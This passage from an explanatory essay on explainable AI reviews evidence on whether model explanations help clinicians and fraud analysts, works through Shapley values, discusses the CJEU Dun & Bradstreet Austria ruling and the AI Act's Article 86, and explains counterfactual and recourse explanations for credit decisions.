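The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of explanation. A doctor can check and dispute a named fact such as "priest's visit", but a bright patch on an X-ray doesn't identify any such fact. The replies give good grounds for wanting reasons, but the respiratory-failure study suggests that heatmaps don't provide them in a form clinicians can use.

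Validation also has gaps. Testing the pneumonia model separately on patients over 80 would have exposed its bias at once, and Jabbour herself recommends looking for biased behaviour before deployment. But somebody has to think of the right subgroup, and few people would think of checking for an X-ray filter. As with the bank's loan applicants, a doctor also can't learn from average accuracy which patients the model is wrong about. Neither side's remedy obviously serves patients. Ploug and Holm (2025) argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that current concepts of explainability can't accommodate patients' interests.

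### Trials and reviews from 2025 and 2026

Recent reviews don't find a consistent benefit from explanations. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) covered 45 studies with at least 30 health professionals each. Explanations improved performance in five of the 13 studies that measured their effect, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

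Ud Din and colleagues report more favourable results for medical images, with a positive effect in 23 of the 34 studies that explicitly measured clinicians' decisions. But a positive effect can mean an improvement over having no AI at all. In one of the positive studies, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with the prediction and SmoothGrad heatmaps. The improvement from adding heatmaps was not significant, and 31 per cent of the decisions the neurosurgeons changed because of them were wrong. The studies also tend to be small, with a median of ten clinicians.

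*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026) has the same problem. In this study, 20 physicians made predictions about patients with lung cancer. Their accuracy in predicting whether the disease would be controlled rose from 57 to 65 per cent when they saw a model's predictions together with SHAP explanations. No phase of the study showed them the model's predictions without SHAP, so the explanations may not have contributed to the gain.

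Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that dermatologists were more accurate when a model's diagnosis came with an explanation than when it came alone. Seventy-six dermatologists each judged 16 skin images, half melanomas and half harmless moles, first with only the model's diagnosis and later with an explanation added. The explanation named a feature that dermatologists themselves use to recognise melanoma and marked where it was. Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on melanomas and accuracy on moles, rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent (p = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

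Everyone saw the explanations second, so some of the gain could come from looking at the images again. Chanda and colleagues doubt this, because physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. An earlier study by the same group found no significant gain, and the images came without the patient's history. Still, these explanations included the "what" that a plain heatmap leaves out.

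The explanations may not have worked by revealing the model's reasoning, however. The network predicts the diagnosis and the visible features through separate outputs, so a feature it predicts may not be the reason for its diagnosis. The feature is still evidence about the mole, and a dermatologist can check for it by looking. Similar past cases offered lay people a comparable advantage. Ud Din and colleagues also consider example-based and concept-based explanations more promising than heatmaps. In one study of 16 readers, example-based explanations raised accuracy from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent. The results of the largest study of this kind, with 118 participants, favoured counterfactual images, but it measured outcomes such as trust and satisfaction, and its participants were not experts.

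Very few studies have tested explanations during real care. In one hospital's emergency department, 45 physicians received a model's reading of chest X-rays for COVID-19 with Grad-CAM heatmaps, and did not change their diagnoses. Another deployment, across three centres, reported a significant improvement. Researchers have studied treatment even less. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues covered, 36 concerned diagnosis and only three concerned prescribing. Ud Din and colleagues found no studies that measured what happened to patients. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reviewed 20 studies of imaging at the bedside or in clinics, and none tested whether explanations influenced a decision.

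Explanations do worst at preventing over-reliance. Six of the studies in the review by Ud Din and colleagues tested this explicitly. Explanations reduced over-reliance in two, increased it in two, and had mixed or no effects in the others. In one of the studies where it increased, clinicians followed the model 86 per cent of the time on patients the researchers had chosen because the model was wrong about them. The two studies where it fell used explanations designed to make clinicians compare, either by presenting evidence for and against a diagnosis or by showing similar cases.

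Written justifications can also lead physicians to accept wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) studied 46 physicians who answered questions with a language model's help. Among physicians whose own answer was wrong, 34 per cent switched to correct advice without a citation and 77 per cent to correct advice with one. Among those whose own answer was right but who received wrong advice, 92 per cent kept their answer when the advice had no citation, compared with 35 per cent when it had one.

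Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*. They found that 88 per cent agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis, and that half of the participants trusted false diagnoses across the explanation methods tested.

Alternatively, the model can give no estimate in some cases and leave the diagnosis to the clinician. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with cases of the same three diseases, heart failure, pneumonia and COPD. Withholding estimates reduced the overall harm from following wrong advice, but clinicians missed the disease more often.

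## Fraud analysts reviewing flagged payments

Online retailers already have people decide a model's doubtful cases. At one large e-commerce merchant, a random forest scores each card payment's fraud risk from 0 to 1000. The merchant automatically approves payments that score below 500 (82.1 per cent of the total) and declines those above 617 (3.2 per cent). Professional fraud analysts review the payments in between, plus some that other rules flag. They check the addresses, the goods, the customer's device and the card's history, and typically decide within about a minute.

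Three studies have tested whether explaining the score helps with this kind of work. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) gave that merchant's payments to three professional analysts. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) tested the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger and more mixed group.

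Feedzai, which sells fraud detection, employs several of the researchers behind each study, and two of them worked on all three. This gave the researchers access to a working system and professional analysts, which few other groups can get, but it also means the three studies are not independent. Commercial interest seems unlikely to have produced the results, though, because they give Feedzai little to advertise.

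### LIME and Shapley values

The analysts in the two earlier studies saw feature attributions, which listed the six features that had contributed most to the score, in red if they pushed it towards fraud and in green if they pushed it away. The attributions came from LIME or from one of two programs for models built out of decision trees, TreeInterpreter and a version of SHAP.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* To explain a prediction, LIME creates many variations of the case by randomly changing its features, and obtains the model's output for each. It then fits a linear model with few terms to these outputs, giving more weight to variations closer to the original case. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. Because the variations are random, the explanation is uncertain, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out.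 Jesus and colleagues used 5,000 variations per payment.

A fraud analyst needs to know whether one payment is genuine and isn't looking for faults in the model. LIME's early successes were in finding such faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy, and found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with either subject.

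SHAP is based on Shapley values, a game-theory rule for dividing a payoff among players. In an explanation, the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Suppose a model scores payments for fraud from 0 to 1 using only two features, the amount and whether the device is new, and it gives one payment a score of 0.80. The score would be 0.10 if neither feature were known, 0.30 with the amount alone, and 0.20 with the new device alone. Together the features raise the score by 0.70, and how much each one adds depends on which is considered first.

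| Order | Amount adds | New device adds |
|---|---|---|
| Amount first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 |
| Device first | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The combination is much more suspicious than either feature alone, and whichever feature comes second gets the credit for it. Neither order is more correct than the other, so the Shapley value is the average over both. The amount receives 0.40 and the device 0.30, which add up to the 0.70 that needed explaining. With more features, the formula is

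φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, S is a set of features that does not include i, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are known. The sum runs over every possible S. The first bracket is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the second is what feature i adds to the score of S. With two features, the first bracket is always one half. With 54 features, as in the fraud data that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used, there are about 18 quadrillion sets to score, so programs have to estimate the sum or use shortcuts.

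Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and justified this rule by showing that only Shapley values have three properties at once: the attributions add up to the prediction, a missing feature receives nothing, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They also showed that a regression like LIME's produces Shapley values if it uses a particular weighting of the variations, which LIME does not use by default.

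### What to put in place of a missing feature

Most models can't score a payment with a feature missing. To get the 0.30 for the amount alone, a program has to fill in the device somehow, and the attributions depend on how it does so.

Suppose the model gives 0.80 to a large payment from a new device, 0.175 to a payment with only one of these warning signs, and about 0.055 to a payment with neither. Of all payments, 20 per cent come from new devices and 4 per cent are large. If the program knows only that a payment is large and draws the device at random from all payments, the average score is 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.175 = 0.30. If it knows only that the device is new and draws the amount in the same way, the average is 0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.175 = 0.20. These are the figures used above, and the Shapley values calculated from them are called marginal Shapley values.

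But fraudsters and big spenders may both favour new devices. Suppose 80 per cent of large payments come from new devices, so 16 per cent of payments from new devices are large. When a payment is known to be large, a program could fill in the device from large payments only. The amount alone then scores 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.175 = 0.675, and by the same reasoning the device alone scores 0.275. Shapley values computed from these scores are called conditional. A simpler program might always fill in missing values from an ordinary payment, with a small amount and a familiar device.

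| Source of the missing value | Amount alone | Device alone | Credit to amount | Credit to device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All payments | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Payments that share the known feature | 0.675 | 0.275 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| One ordinary payment | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The payment and the model are the same in every row. An analyst who reads that the device contributed 0.37 will probably investigate the device, while one who reads 0.15 may not.

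Drawing values from all payments creates combinations that rarely or never occur. Using conditional values avoids this but credits features for being correlated with others. Even if the model ignored the device, the device would receive some credit, because a new device makes a large amount more likely. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, noted that some published approaches credit features the model doesn't use, and argued that having so many versions makes the uniqueness result meaningless. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* also attributes the known problems to the choice of v, not to Shapley's averaging.

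Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values but suggested simplifying the calculation by assuming that features are independent, which amounts to drawing values from all payments. Researchers who want true conditional values have to estimate how the features depend on each other, because this is typically unknown (*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026). Two SHAP explanations of the same payment can therefore conflict, which is a problem for analysts and a more serious one for auditors.

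### The first test with professional analysts

Jesus and colleagues selected 1,300 payments from the merchant's review band so that half were fraudulent. The three analysts could approve or decline each payment. They reviewed 200 payments with only the transaction data, then 200 with the model's score added, and finally 300 with each of the three kinds of explanation.

With the data alone, the analysts were right 62 per cent of the time and took 60 seconds per payment. With the score, they took 45 seconds but were right only 51 per cent of the time, no better than tossing a coin. Adding explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy, bringing it to between 57 and 60 per cent, depending on the method, but this improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant. The drop from 62 to 51 per cent was significant only by a lenient threshold (p = 0.08).

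The analysts liked LIME least, perhaps because its explanations were repetitive. One feature appeared in nearly 90 per cent of them, and LIME used only 34 of the 111 available features, compared with 89 for SHAP and 107 for TreeInterpreter. LIME and SHAP each listed six features for a payment, and on average fewer than half were the same. Yet the analysts' accuracy did not differ significantly between the methods, so their preferences were a poor guide to which explanation helped them most.

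### Real fraud rates, lost dollars and fake explanations

Amarasinghe and colleagues thought this test was too far from real work. About 15 per cent of the payments that analysts normally review are fraudulent, compared with half in the test. Analysts can also normally escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, who may phone the customer. Their new study restored both conditions and had the analysts review 500 payments with each kind of information.

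It also replaced accuracy as the main outcome. When 15 per cent of payments are fraudulent, an analyst who approves everything is right 85 per cent of the time, which is more than the three professionals managed under any condition. The new measure, percent dollar regret, is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned:

PDR = Σ (cost of each wrong decision) / Σ (value of each legitimate payment)

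The researchers set the costs after analysing past transactions and talking to the analysts. Approving a fraudulent payment costs three times its amount. Blocking a legitimate one costs 0.8 times its amount, because the customer may well pay with another card and probably won't leave for good. A legitimate payment is worth four times its amount, since customers come back.

If 15 of 100 payments of $100 each are fraudulent, perfect decisions would earn 85 × $400 = $34,000. An analyst who wrongly blocks six fewer legitimate customers becomes six percentage points more accurate, but saves only 6 × $80 = $480, or 1.4 per cent of that revenue. Catching two more frauds raises accuracy by only two points but saves $600.

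The researchers also added two kinds of fake explanation. One listed randomly chosen features. The other listed irrelevant details, such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address or the number of cents in the price, randomly coloured red or green. If the fakes worked as well as real explanations, the real ones couldn't be helping because of their content.

| Information shown | Dollar regret (%) | Mean time (s) | Accuracy (%) | Fraud caught (%) | Escalated (%) |
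|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 48.6 | 5.9 |
| Data and score | 8.9 | 51.3 | 82.2 | 49.3 | 2.2 |
| With SHAP | 9.7 | 67.3 | 81.9 | 38.4 | 3.2 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 65.6 | 80.9 | 40.5 | 2.8 |
| With LIME | 11.6 | 57.7 | 83.2 | 38.7 | 2.6 |
| With random features | 9.0 | 56.3 | 82.7 | 38.7 | 1.2 |
| With irrelevant details | 9.7 | 62.2 | 81.2 | 29.9 | 1.6 |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate. They blocked fewer legitimate customers but didn't catch more fraud, so dollar regret hardly changed. Adding explanations to the score did not significantly change dollar regret, accuracy or the share of fraud caught. SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts, by about 16 and 14 seconds respectively. Analysts made much the same decisions with fake explanations as with real ones.

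The times depend heavily on an assumption by Amarasinghe and colleagues, who added ten minutes for every escalated payment to allow for the senior analyst's work. Escalating 5.9 per cent of payments adds 35 seconds to the average, while escalating 2.2 per cent adds 13. The difference accounts for 22 of the 28 seconds that the score appeared to save. By the same calculation, escalations account for about 6 of the 16 seconds that SHAP appeared to add, so most of that delay was the analysts' own time.

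The real explanations made the analysts more confident in their decisions, although the increase for SHAP was not significant. They said they were sure 24 per cent of the time with the score alone, 27 per cent with SHAP, 33 per cent with TreeInterpreter and 36 per cent with LIME. With the fake explanations they were about as confident as with the score alone, and they rated the information much lower. So they could tell a sensible explanation from nonsense, but this did not show in their decisions. They also did not escalate significantly fewer payments when they felt surer.

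Amarasinghe and colleagues overstate the contrast with the earlier study when they call their conclusion drastically different. They say the earlier study attributed a significant gain in accuracy to the explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The effect of the score did reverse, from lowering accuracy by 11 points in the earlier study to raising it by 6 in the later one. The researchers suspect that the earlier sample distorted the analysts' judgment because it contained far more fraud than they were used to. This is plausible, but so much changed between the studies that we can't tell which change mattered.

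The study is stronger evidence against a large benefit from these explanations than against any effect at all. Only about 75 of the 500 payments in each condition were fraudulent, so the fall in the share of fraud caught, from 49 to 39 per cent, amounts to about eight payments. The study could easily have missed a real harm of that size. The conditions also came in a fixed order, with SHAP the first explanation and the fake explanations last, and the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations as they went.

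In interviews after the experiment, one analyst said that an explanation that made no sense was a reason to stop using explanations, and that reviewing was much faster without them. Another had carefully checked the explanations against the data, which analysts might not have time to do at work. The analysts wanted to know how accurate an explanation had been for earlier payments and whether it matched their team's usual reasoning. At work, they get regular feedback on their mistakes, which the experiment did not give them.

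### Eight versions of the Shapley value

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether the choice of Shapley value makes a difference to the people who read it. They compared eight versions, which differ in how they fill in missing features, with a condition that showed the score but no explanation. Thirty-seven participants completed 3,735 case reviews under randomly assigned conditions.

Only five of the study's participants were professional fraud analysts, though many of the others knew machine learning and Shapley values well. Four of the five datasets concerned health risks in pregnancy, German loan applicants, American home-equity credit and personal income, not payment fraud. The results are therefore better evidence about people who review risk scores in general than about fraud analysts.

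For each case, participants saw the model's score, a bar chart of the four largest attributions, short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high", and the data. They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and called the explanation clear or confusing. The table gives odds ratios with standard errors. A ratio above 1 for accuracy or confidence means an improvement over no explanation, and a ratio above 1 for clarity means that participants found the version clearer than average.

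| Version | Source of missing values | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zero | 1.04 ± 0.20 | 1.20 ± 0.15 | 0.57 ± 0.06 |
| Mean baseline | The feature's average | 1.05 ± 0.21 | 1.49 ± 0.19 | 1.17 ± 0.14 |
| Uniform | Any value in the feature's range | 0.84 ± 0.16 | 1.02 ± 0.13 | 0.79 ± 0.09 |
| Marginal | Past cases, all missing features together | 0.76 ± 0.14 | 1.11 ± 0.14 | 1.18 ± 0.14 |
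| Joint-marginal | Past cases, each feature separately | 1.19 ± 0.23 | 1.20 ± 0.16 | 1.52 ± 0.19 |
| Conditional | Past cases similar on the known features | 0.99 ± 0.19 | 1.58 ± 0.20 | 1.23 ± 0.14 |
| Counterfactual | An altered case with a different result | 1.02 ± 0.20 | 1.55 ± 0.20 | 1.25 ± 0.16 |
| Filtered conditional | Past cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 ± 0.15 | 1.30 ± 0.16 | 0.68 ± 0.08 |

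No version reliably improved accuracy. Three versions (mean baseline, conditional and counterfactual) raised confidence, with odds ratios of about 1.5 to 1.6. If 30 per cent of ratings were "strong" without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that to 40 per cent. Participants found the joint-marginal version clearest, even though it ignores every connection between features and so creates more unrealistic combinations than the marginal version.

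The accuracy estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. For the conditional version, the standard error implies a 95 per cent interval of about 0.68 to 1.44 for the odds ratio. If people were right 75 per cent of the time without an explanation, they could be right between 67 and 81 per cent of the time with one.

The explanations shown to participants may also have been inaccurate. Exact Shapley values take too long to compute for a live system, so the researchers trained neural networks to predict each version's attributions. They describe the networks as highly accurate, and for most versions the network picked the same top feature as a slower reference calculation in 80 to 90 per cent of cases. But the figure was only 63 per cent for the conditional version and 53 per cent for the counterfactual one. These are two of the three versions that raised confidence, so participants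 may have been reassured partly by bars in the wrong order.

### Whether the extra confidence is automation bias

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude from the gap between confidence and accuracy that explanations create a severe risk of automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's advice. The gap is a warning sign, because people who feel surer without being right more often may check less. But a confident person can still reject bad advice, so the gap doesn't measure how often participants followed the model when it was wrong.

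To measure over-reliance, as the maze experiments with lay people did, one would compare how often people followed the model's score, with and without an explanation, in cases where the score suggested the wrong decision. The researchers have published their data, which record each decision, the model's prediction and the explanation shown, so somebody could still make this comparison.

It might well confirm their suspicion, because gains and losses can roughly cancel out in the average, as they did among the lay people who judged beer reviews. Participants in this study were also much less likely to be right when the score was far from the truth (odds ratio 0.19). They may have been following the score, or the cases the model gets wrong may also tend to mislead people. The figure covers reviews with and without explanations, so it can't show that explanations made things worse.

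The extra confidence could be harmless. Participants may have been less confident than their accuracy justified, in which case the increase would bring their confidence closer to their accuracy. Giving a rating of "strong" also had no consequences for them. When Amarasinghe and colleagues let analysts act on their confidence by escalating, explanations raised the ratings but barely changed what the analysts did. Still, a retailer that judged explanations by analysts' confidence would have bought them, and its analysts would have worked more slowly for no measurable benefit.

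### Scoring explanations without analysts

Researchers often use proxy metrics instead of studies like these to choose between explanation methods. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues calculated several of these metrics for every version and tested whether the metrics predicted what participants thought.

Deletion and insertion scores are meant to measure faithfulness. For deletion, a program removes features from a case one at a time, starting with the one that the explanation ranks highest, and records how uncertain the model becomes. If the ranking is right, uncertainty should rise quickly. The score is

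1 − (1/d) Σₖ [H(k) − H(0)] / [H(d) − H(0)]

where H(k) is the model's uncertainty after the program has removed k features. Lower is better. Suppose a model with three features has an uncertainty of 0.2 to begin with, and that it rises to 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 as the features go. The three fractions are 0.625, 0.875 and 1, so the score is 0.17. If a worse ranking produces 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 instead, the score is 0.50. Insertion works the other way round. The program puts features back in order of importance and records how quickly the model regains its certainty, and higher is better.

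Sensitivity measures whether an explanation is stable. It divides the change in the attributions after a small change to the input by the change in the model's output:

‖φ(x + ε) − φ(x)‖ / ( |f(x + ε) − f(x)| + δ )

Here ε is the change to the input x, f is the model, and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A high value means the explanation changes a lot while the prediction barely changes, as might happen with two nearly identical payments.

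Sparsity measures how concentrated the credit is on a few features, on the assumption that short explanations are easier to understand. The researchers divided the sum of the attributions' absolute values by the square root of the sum of their squares. For the payment with attributions of 0.40 and 0.30, this gives 0.70 / 0.50 = 1.4. If the amount had received all 0.70, the result would be 1. A lower number means a more concentrated explanation.

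None of these measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence in the way researchers usually assume. Participants found the zero baseline the most confusing of the eight, although it had the best deletion score. They found the filtered conditional version the second most confusing, although it had the best insertion score and the most concentrated attributions.

The researchers also report a negative association between sparsity and confidence, which they take as evidence against the idea that shorter explanations are easier to understand. This result is hard to interpret because their ratio falls as explanations become more concentrated. A negative association with the ratio itself would therefore mean that concentrated explanations made people more confident, not less. Participants also saw only four bars, so an explanation that spread credit over 54 features took up no more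 of the screen than one that spread it over five. This may be one reason the measure performed so badly.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend keeping proxy metrics for debugging, to check whether an explanation is faithful to the model. The deletion score has problems even for this purpose, because it assumes that a model becomes less certain as features are removed. In the worked example, the model becomes more certain when its score falls from 0.80 to 0.10, since 0.10 is closer to a definite no than 0.80 is to a definite yes.

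The standard objection is more general: deleting a feature means replacing it with something, as with Shapley values, which may create inputs that never appeared in training. For instance, if the program sets the amount to zero, the model has to score a $0 card payment from a new device. The model's uncertainty may jump because the amount was important to the original prediction, or simply because the training data contained no $0 payments.

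## A customer refused a phone contract over a credit score

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated her as not creditworthy enough. She asked the credit agency for an explanation, and the dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). Its ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), sets out what someone in her position can demand.

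The customer, whom the court calls CK, had one decision and one explanation, unlike a fraud analyst, who sees many explanations and can learn which to ignore. CK needed to know whether the decision was based on a mistake, whether to contest it, and what she could do to get a contract.

### What the credit agency told her

The agency was Bisnode, now Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. D&B appealed, arguing that its method was a trade secret. It had given CK a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had counted equally towards it. In October 2019 a federal court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand the score.

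The score D&B had given her was also good. The Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), Vienna's administrative court, noted that according to D&B's account, CK was particularly creditworthy, while the phone operator had concluded the opposite from the actual rating. The judges thought it highly likely that D&B's information was false. After losing in 2019, D&B told CK nothing more. The city of Vienna, which should have enforced the ruling, declined to do so because it thought D&B had already told her enough.

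### A formula she could check or an account she could follow

The Vienna court asked a university professor to determine what D&B would have to hand over. He wanted CK to receive the data used, the formula, the value D&B had assigned to each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. He also wanted her to receive the neighbouring intervals, so she could see, for example, at what age her value would have changed, and a list of the scores D&B had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

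CK could recalculate her own score from the formula and the values, and use other people's scores to check whether D&B really used that formula. The CJEU instead began with what she needed to understand, and held that she has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result.

| What the expert wanted CK to have | What the CJEU decided |
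|---|---|
| Her own data | She can obtain them under the general right of access, and the explanation must make clear which of them D&B used |
| The formula | A complex formula is not a sufficient explanation, and neither is a detailed description of every step |
| The values and intervals | The Vienna court could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result |
| Other people's scores | If these are protected, D&B must give them to the authority or a court, which decides what CK may see |

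The CJEU added that the complexity of a model does not excuse a company from explaining it. The GDPR entitles people to contest an automated decision, and the court reasoned that they can't do so effectively unless they understand the reasons for it. If D&B had given the phone operator a different profile from the one it described to CK, she could see the profile the operator received, and D&B would have to explain how it was produced.

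The ruling suits most customers better than the expert's list, because few of them could use a scoring formula. But the expert had a good reason for his list, since D&B had probably told CK something untrue. She couldn't tell whether the claim about equal weights was true, and she can't tell whether a plain sentence about her address is true either. She has a right to a true explanation, but not necessarily to the information she would need to check it.

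The court's ruling on trade secrets partly makes up for this. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the customer sees. The same applies to other people's personal data. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Even if CK never sees the formula, it may therefore still be useful to an official who can check D&B's account against it.

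### What followed in Austria

Less than two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for credit agencies, warning that the standard was now high and that a general description of credit scoring would probably not meet it. An explanation has to concern the individual customer, and agencies that fail to give one risk a fine. In September 2025, the Datenschutzbehörde partly upheld a complaint against an energy supplier that had not explained an automated credit check.

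Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since limited who can claim an explanation. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019. Such companies use scores to decide whether a customer may pay by invoice or in instalments. A lower court ruled that the agency owed him an explanation, but the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned this in June 2026 because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a concrete decision about him based on the score, and the possibility of one was not enough.

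CK would meet this condition, because the operator refused her and gave the credit check as the reason. A shopper whose screen never offers payment by invoice would find it harder to meet. He may not know that anyone made a decision about him, and he can get the explanation that could have told him only if it is shown that someone did.

### When Article 86 of the AI Act applies

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides a further right to an explanation. According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), it covers decisions that a deployer (an organisation using an AI system) bases on the output of most kinds of high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters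 Into Force* (2026) names credit assessment among the listed uses.

The deployer has to explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of that decision. Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help a customer whose application an employee rejected after looking at a score. But if a phone operator only buys scores from an agency that runs the model, the two companies may dispute which of them is the deployer.

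They may also dispute whether the right applies yet. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the new regulation neither amends nor postpones it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) likewise shows the general date as unchanged except for provisions with their own dates.

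*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless treats Article 86 as following the postponed timetable in practice. The postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so a lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027. The wording of the postponement does not extend it to Article 86, but a customer who relies on the article before then should expect this objection.

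Another amendment by the European Parliament and Council covers high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules start to apply. The Act binds operators of these systems only if the design later changes significantly. A lender that keeps an old scoring model could therefore argue that Article 86 never applies to it. Public authorities, however, have to comply by August 2030.

Until then, most customers will have to rely on the GDPR. Loan applicants can also use the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since November 2026 and entitles them to an explanation of an automated credit assessment. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes the GDPR as an important guide to what that explanation should contain, because the two laws have similar wording, but notes that not everyone agrees.

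### Searching for the smallest change

The explanation the CJEU suggested for CK is counterfactual, a kind that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018) had proposed for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it and see what would have to change to get a different one, without the company having to disclose its model.

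Their method searches for an altered applicant x′ who is as similar as possible to the real applicant x but gets the desired result:

arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered applicant, y′ is the output she wants, and d measures how far the two applicants are apart. The program increases λ until the output is close enough to y′, and among the alterations that achieve this it looks for the one with the smallest d. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues add up the changes in all features after dividing each by that feature's typical spread in the data:

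d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of people's values from the middle value. An extra €1,000 of income then counts as a small change if incomes vary widely. Adding up absolute changes tends to produce explanations that alter only one or two features, which are easier to read.

Suppose an invented lender approves anyone who scores at least 5, and calculates the score as

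2 × income − 3 × missed payments + years at address

An applicant with an income of 3 (in units of, say, €10,000), two missed payments and one year at her address scores 6 − 6 + 1 = 1, so the lender refuses her. The table compares her with the average person.

| | Applicant | Average person | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| Years at address | 1 | 5 | −4 |
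| Total score | 1 | 11.5 | −10.5 |

For a model that only adds up weighted features, the figures in the last column are also the Shapley values measured against the average person. Missed payments contributed most to the refusal and income contributed least.

The applicant needs four more points. Two more units of income would provide them, since 10 − 6 + 1 = 5, and so would four more years at her address. With no missed payments she would score 7, but she can't undo the ones she has missed. The least important reason is therefore the most useful one to act on, and if the lender tells her only the most important reason, she learns nothing about how to get a loan.

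Which change is smallest depends on how distance is measured. If one unit of any feature counts the same, two more units of income and two fewer missed payments are equally small changes. Suppose instead that each change is divided by the feature's typical spread, which is 1 for income, 0.5 for missed payments and 3 for years at the address. The distances are then 2 for the income change, 4 for the missed payments and 1.33 for four more years at the address, so the program would select the four years. The model has not changed, and all three counterfactuals are true.

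### Changes a person can make

In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) search only among changes that the applicant could make. Their program solves

minimise cost(a) such that f(x + a) = approved and a is in A(x)

where a is a set of changes and A(x) contains the changes open to this applicant. In the example, A(x) would rule out fewer missed payments. If she could earn only one more unit, the program would add two years at her address, because 8 − 6 + 3 = 5. For linear models, the search is exhaustive, so when it finds nothing, the applicant has no recourse under the limits someone has entered. An auditor can run it on everyone a lender refused and count how many people could do nothing about the decision.

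Changing one feature may also change another. Suppose our applicant earns two more units by taking a job in another city. Her time at her address drops to zero, so her score is 10 − 6 + 0 = 4, and the lender refuses her again even though she did what the explanation recommended.

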